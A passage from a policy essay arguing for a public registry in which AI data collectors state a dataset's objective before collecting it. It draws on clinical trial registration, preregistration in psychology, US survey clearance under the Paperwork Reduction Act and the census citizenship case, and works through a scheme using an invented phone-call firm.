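Orr slightly understates what AB 2013 requires, since two of the law's required topics concern purpose, but developers have mostly answered in general terms. There is also a case for laws that cover only a dataset's contents. A regulator with access to the data could count the pages from a given site, but could not easily check whether a stated reason was the real one, and companies are good at writing reasons that sound respectable. A reason is more credible if the company recorded it before it knew how the data would turn out, but none of the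 rules on public summaries requires this.

Kochetkov sorted the provisions of 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents on copyright and AI, mostly from the EU and the US, into eight categories and found a similar gap. Reflexivity was the least common category, especially in the American documents. One person did all the sorting, and copyright documents aren't an obvious place to look for reflexivity. Kochetkov also left out data protection law, which contains the EU's clearest duty to think before acting.

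### Proposals in other countries

Most proposals elsewhere also concern what datasets contain, usually because authors and artists want to know whether developers have used their work. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would make developers disclose their use of copyrighted material.

In Canada, a government consultation on AI transparency closed in September 2026. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026), a submission by a law professor at the University of Ottawa, recommends a law requiring developers to disclose which works are in their training data. The law would also cover companies' safety policies and government requests for users' data.

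In 2025, the UK House of Lords voted several times to amend a data bill so that AI developers would have to disclose the copyrighted material they train on. The government resisted, and the final act only required ministers to report on the subject. British collecting societies, which collect royalties for authors and publishers, are developing a licence under which AI developers would pay to train on their members' work.

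Japan's 2025 AI law relies on persuasion and has no fines. A government draft code published that December would have generative AI developers disclose an outline of their training data or explain publicly why they won't. Developers that declined would not have to explain their choice of data.

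## How could a duty to state objectives be made to work?

None of the laws on public summaries requires developers to state what their data are for before collecting them. Medicine, psychology and US government surveys have all tried some version of that duty, and researchers have measured the results. Their findings can help anyone designing such a duty for AI data, partly because they show how people get around it.

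### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the drug does nothing and the researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can pick that one. Similarly, a team that decides on a dataset's purpose after collecting it can pick whichever purpose the data happen to suit.

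The remedy is trial registration, in which researchers enter the trial in a public database and name its primary outcome in advance. A 1997 law created the main US database, ClinicalTrials.gov.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, but only two of the 25 published later (8%) did. All of the later teams, and none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publishing.

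Kaplan and Irvin say this before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. They could rule out one rival explanation, since researchers tested treatments against a placebo about as often in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The best evidence that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success.

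According to the paper, however, twelve of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their teams can't have registered at the outset. They named an outcome publicly before they published, which is a weaker commitment than naming it before recruiting anyone.

### Outcomes that change after registration

Researchers can update a registry entry at any time, and often do. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, and compared a random sample of 292 with the published papers. The primary outcome changed at some point in 55% of the sample. In 23% of the sample the change was major, meaning that researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. Only two of the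 161 papers about trials with a change mentioned it.

In 14% of the sample, the latest registry entry matched the paper, and only someone who read the entry's history would have noticed the change. These figures are rough, because the people comparing entries with papers agreed only moderately on what counted as a change (kappa 0.46).

A change doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that registered and published outcomes differ in about a third of trials, and they note that some changes have good scientific reasons. But in one set of 82 major discrepancies, 54 favoured a significant result. They also describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, where 1 means the treatment made no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the result was highly significant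 under some definitions and far from significant under others. The phone-call firm has at least as much freedom in defining "distressed".

Some researchers register too late or too vaguely for anyone to hold them to their stated objectives. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) checked the registration of 559 published trials. Four were unregistered, 92 (16.5%) were registered only after the trial had finished, and 74 (13.2%) were registered without a clear primary outcome. Other researchers don't register at all. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled eight studies of trials that began recruiting after 2005 and found registrations for about 65%.

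### Filing a plan, and having somebody review it

Psychologists have tried two ways of committing to a research plan in advance. In a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers and decides whether to publish before the results exist. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their plan online without needing approval.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers chose which format to use, so those who opted for registered reports may have been testing less likely ideas. Journals had also promised to publish registered reports whatever the results, which removed a motive to exaggerate that a dataset review would leave in place.

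Ordinary preregistration had less effect than registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found no lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. The preregistered studies more often included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed, and they typically had larger samples. Earlier comparisons found fewer positive results with preregistration, but they included registered reports.

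These comparisons weren't experiments either, but they suggest that a duty only to file an objective would achieve less than a duty to have somebody review it. They also suggest that filing helps most with items specifically listed in a template, such as a sample size calculation.

### Asking permission to ask questions

A US federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people normally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office. The process comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, and it is probably the closest thing to a compulsory pre-collection review that already runs at scale. According to the government's own *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, it goes like this:

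1. The agency publishes a notice explaining what it wants to collect, from whom, why, how long people will need to answer, and how it will use the answers. The public has 60 days to comment.
2. The agency considers the comments and revises its plan.
3. It publishes a second notice, with 30 more days for comment, and sends the Office the whole package, including the actual forms and the interviewers' instructions.
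4. The Office questions the agency and makes a decision, typically within 60 days.

The agency has to show that the collection has "practical utility". The collection fails this test if the questions are ambiguous, the method is unduly biased, or the agency couldn't process the answers in time to use them. A good reviewer would look for the same faults in a plan for training data.

Enforcement depends partly on the public. Approved forms carry a control number, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) explains that nobody may be penalised for ignoring a form that lacks a valid one. An agency that skips the review therefore loses its power to compel answers, even if no inspector finds out.

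Review under the Paperwork Reduction Act is slow and draws few public comments. Most agencies allow six to nine months for approval, and agencies sometimes give up on collecting information because approval takes too long, then decide without it. Mechanick (2025), in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, reports that only about 7% of the first notices in a 2004 sample drew any comment, and a 2012 study put the share of collections with comments at 8.7%. The 2012 study also estimated that the Office improves a few hundred out of a few thousand collections a year.

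Some reviews are well worth the effort, though. One reviewer noticed that 95% of the inspection reports truck drivers had to file recorded no defects, and the agency then stopped requiring those reports. Mechanick wants to keep the reviews, cut the comment periods and concentrate on the most important collections. Both critics and defenders of the Act rely on counts and individual cases, because nobody in this debate has compared similar surveys with and without clearance.

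### The census question and its stated reason

The first Trump administration planned to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued.

Evidence from the lawsuit conflicted with that explanation. According to the Supreme Court's account, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), Ross had been determined to add the question since taking office, had contacted the attorney general to ask whether the Justice Department would request it, and "adopted the Voting Rights Act rationale late in the process".

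On 27 June 2019 the Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, by five votes to four, because the department's explanation didn't match the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", as The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) reported. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the justices held that adding a citizenship question broke neither the Census Act nor the constitutional clause on counting the population. The census went ahead without the question.

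A stated purpose can therefore be false even when the law requires one, and a reader of the official explanation would not have known. The judges could tell only because they had dated internal records. Establishing this also took a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court.

### Who could require a stated objective for AI data?

Several kinds of organisation could demand one. They differ mainly in when they deal with a team and in what they can withhold.

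| Who requires it | When they deal with the team | What they can withhold | Whom they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and regulator | At any stage | Permission to sell; they can also impose fines | Few, but laws are slow, and companies challenge them in court |
| Research funder | Before collection | The grant | Companies that spend their own money |
| Conference or journal | After collection | Publication | Anyone who doesn't want to publish |
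| Hosting platform | When the team uploads the data | A place on the site, or visibility there | Private datasets, and teams that go to another site |
| Buyer, such as a city council | Before a purchase, often long after collection | The contract | Sellers with no public customers |
| The company itself | Before collection | The project's budget | Nobody inside, but managers can waive their own rule |

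Regulators, funders and companies are in the best position to enforce a duty to state objectives, because they can act while the team has only a plan. Conferences and hosting platforms see a dataset only once it is finished, as buyers often do. Medical journals also see a trial only after it ends, yet many major ones began to require advance registration as a condition of publication. A conference could do the same by announcing now that, in two years, it will accept a new dataset only if its objective was dated before collection. NeurIPS already requires descriptions of finished datasets, so the new requirement would be the date.

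The rule also has to cover changes of plan. If changing an objective brings a penalty, teams will write objectives so vague that they never need changing. It makes more sense to penalise missing or false records and let teams change their objectives freely, as long as the old versions stay visible.

### A scheme, worked through

One workable arrangement would combine several of the organisations in the table. A law would cover high-risk uses such as the phone-call firm's, and funders, conferences and public buyers would apply the same rules to everyone else. All of them would use one public registry, so each team would file only once. The rules might be as follows.

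- Who files. The requester files, because it decides the objective and the categories. A labelling company with a client's deadline to meet can't answer for choices it didn't make.
- When. The requester files before it collects data from more than 100 people or orders labels for them. Small pilots need no filing, much as US agencies can do most usability testing without clearance. Taking over an existing dataset for a new purpose counts as collecting. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid the duty would be to scrape or reuse.
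- What. The record fits on a page. It states the objective, the proxy, the uses the team rules out and at least one requirement that the data could fail. The requester attaches the actual consent message and the actual instructions to annotators.
- Waiting. Most requesters get a number and a date at once and can start the same day. For high-risk uses, an independent reviewer has 20 working days to object or ask questions, and silence counts as approval.
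- Visibility. The public sees the objective, the excluded uses, the categories and the history of changes. Only the regulator sees the names of suppliers, the detailed sources and the budget.
- Changes. Each new version needs a reason, and nobody can delete an old one. The final datasheet has to list every change to the objective.
- Checks. Software looks for blanks. The regulator draws one record in 20 each year and compares it with emails and meeting notes from before the filing date.
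- Failure. A team without a record can't publish at the conference or sell to the public buyer. A late record is valid but the registry marks it "late". Fines are for false records and, in high-risk uses, missing ones, and they rise with the company's turnover.

Here is how the firm's year would look under these rules. The firm and its dates are invented, as before.

| Date | What the firm does | What anyone can see | What only the regulator can see |
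|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Files Version 1.0, and the reviewer has no objection | The objective, "find callers whom a counsellor would transfer", and the excluded uses, including rating staff | The helpline's name and the budget |
| 14 April | Files Version 1.1 after its pilot, with a new question for annotators | Both questions, and the reason for the change | The pilot's agreement scores |
| 1 September | Has only 180 transfer calls instead of 300, and files Version 1.2, "find upset callers" | Both objectives, and the reason | The email that proposed the switch |
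| 10 September | Answers the reviewer, who asks whether callers agreed to the new purpose | That the review is still open | The consent log |
| 10 November | Finishes asking callers again and trains its model | A datasheet that lists both changes | The recordings that it deleted because callers refused |

The September entry is the important one. Holst and colleagues found that this kind of change is almost never disclosed in papers, so the registry should show the first and latest objectives side by side instead of leaving readers to search the history.

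If the firm also prints the number at the top of the annotators' instructions, an annotator can look up what the labels are for, which workers at the labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia often couldn't find out. A labelling company could refuse any order without a number. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints for facts such as what annotators earned, and an annotator who can see the official record can more easily notice mistakes in it.

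Random checks fall mostly on big companies, and probably should. If the regulator draws 5% of records each year, a company with 30 records has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of having at least one checked, compared with 5% for a team with a single record.

An annual fee on large developers could fund a dataset registry, while small teams file for free. Shen and colleagues mention that California funds a registry of data brokers by charging the brokers an annual fee.

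The duty would need one adjustment for web-scale data. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 small models on different versions of its data, and requiring a separate filing for each would be unreasonable. US agencies can get one approval for a series of similar surveys, and a developer could likewise file once for a series of filtering experiments. In that filing, the developer would state which scores it will use to choose between versions and which kinds of text it will check for losses. It would add the final filter rules before the main training run.

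### Boilerplate

The most discouraging evidence for any such scheme comes from public buyers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, gives to companies that sell AI systems to its members. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics including data, testing and intended use. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy such systems.

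Of the 39 forms, 22 got the lowest score on training data. One seller wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Sellers often treated the form as an advertisement, which isn't surprising, because the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable list of products and mainly checks whether the form is complete.

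The form was poorly suited to its purpose in ways a registry could avoid. Open questions invite general answers, so the firm in the scheme attaches its consent message and its annotators' instructions instead of describing them. These are hard to fill with boilerplate because staff have to work from them. For the same reason, the firm must state one requirement that the data could fail, such as "at least 300 calls that a counsellor would transfer" rather than "high-quality, diverse calls".

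Some registry entries would still contain empty language, so a human reviewer should be able to ask follow-up questions. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that buyers use the form to start a conversation and rely on tests and independent audits for the assessment. One official described a seller that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. This example supports letting the reviewer ask questions before anyone mentions fines.

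Miceli and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that a legal duty would become mere paperwork. They regard documentation as separate from reflection and not enough to bring it about, and would rather have policy create the conditions for people to think. A registry cannot check whether people have done that thinking.

A duty can put the work on the schedule. Several of Miceli and colleagues' interviewees thought regulation would be an excellent incentive to document. One engineer in Barcelona said companies wouldn't put off documentation if it were part of the deadline. The scoping review of documentation tools called for organisations to supply the records and experts that individuals lack. A 20-day review gives the firm's clinical lead a deadline for reading the plan and a reason to ask the product manager for half a day to discuss it. Some teams would use that time badly, and the psychology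 results suggest that teams without an outside reviewer would change less.

### Invented purposes

A company can file a respectable objective and keep its real one to itself. Suppose the phone-call firm mainly wants to rate its staff by how upset their callers sound, but it files "find callers in danger" as its objective and starts recording. Nothing in the record would reveal the real objective, and a reviewer who talks to the firm for an hour might not notice it either.

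The filing date helps with a different and probably more common case, in which a team makes up a reason afterwards because somebody asked for one. A firm that has to file before recording can't wait to see what the data are good for.

The excluded uses constrain the firm with a hidden purpose more than the stated objective does. If the firm has publicly ruled out rating staff, a call handler who later gets a warning based on the system's scores can point to the record. If it leaves staff ratings off its list, the reviewer can ask why. The emails the regulator reads in its yearly sample would show the real purpose only if someone had written it down, as Ross's department did, and executives who expect an inspection may be more careful about what they write.

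### Secrets

Companies will object that the registry reveals their current projects to competitors. Small sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they send to a public body may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". xAI made a similar argument in court about its datasets.

But the same study suggests that an objective is among the least secret parts of a project. Sellers were most open about what their systems were for, which they have to tell customers anyway, and 16 of the 39 got the highest score on that. The sensitive details are usually the sources and the processing, which the scheme keeps private. A company with an unannounced product has a better case for secrecy, and the registry could hold back its objective until launch, or for two years at most.

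A company that doesn't trust the regulator with its file could keep it and publish only a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the document. Changing a single word produces a different code, so the company can later prove what it wrote and when. But a company could cheat by registering fingerprints of ten different objectives and later revealing only the one that fits. To prevent this, the registry would have to link every fingerprint to a project and make the company reveal all the documents behind them during a check.

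Many sellers in the study had built on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. Secrecy also causes this problem, and no confidentiality rule can solve it. These sellers could file an objective for their own data and give the registry number of the underlying model, if its developer had one.

### Small teams and slower research

The same paperwork burdens some data collectors more than others. Writing about government forms in general, Mechanick notes that small businesses tend to lack compliance staff and that identical demands can favour large companies. At the data companies Miceli and colleagues studied, start-up clients wanted as little paperwork as possible. Even a one-page record is a nuisance for a student collecting 500 photographs of street signs, but the threshold of 100 people exempts that student because the photographs aren't of people.

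The US experience with surveys suggests that the form costs less than the delay. The 2012 study put the direct cost of clearance at $7 million to $10 million a year. Spread over about 3,000 reviews, that would be roughly $3,000 each. Mechanick considers the delay much more costly, though hard to quantify. A duty to file with no wait avoids most of the cost of delay, so the scheme has a waiting period only for high-risk projects, and it lasts weeks instead of months.

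Even 20 days may be too long for some projects, such as recording calls during the first week of an epidemic, so the scheme would need an emergency route. The Paperwork Reduction Act has one, with approval that lasts up to 180 days. People tend to claim more emergencies once they learn that the emergency route is faster, so the registry should publish how often each company has used it.

In research, the fear is that people who must commit to a plan will do duller work and publish it later. The evidence from psychology is fairly reassuring. The preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined took no longer to publish than studies that weren't preregistered. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 similar ordinary papers. They rated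 the registered reports about as novel and creative, and considerably more rigorous. But all of these studies were published, so we can't tell from them how many ideas people dropped because of the extra steps.

The objection is stronger for datasets than for experiments, because an experiment usually answers one question, while a good dataset can have dozens of uses that its makers never thought of. If every new use needed a new record and a review, some useful work wouldn't happen. Reuse for research that affects nobody directly could require only a single line added to the existing record. A company that wants to turn a research dataset into a product that judges people would have to file in full.
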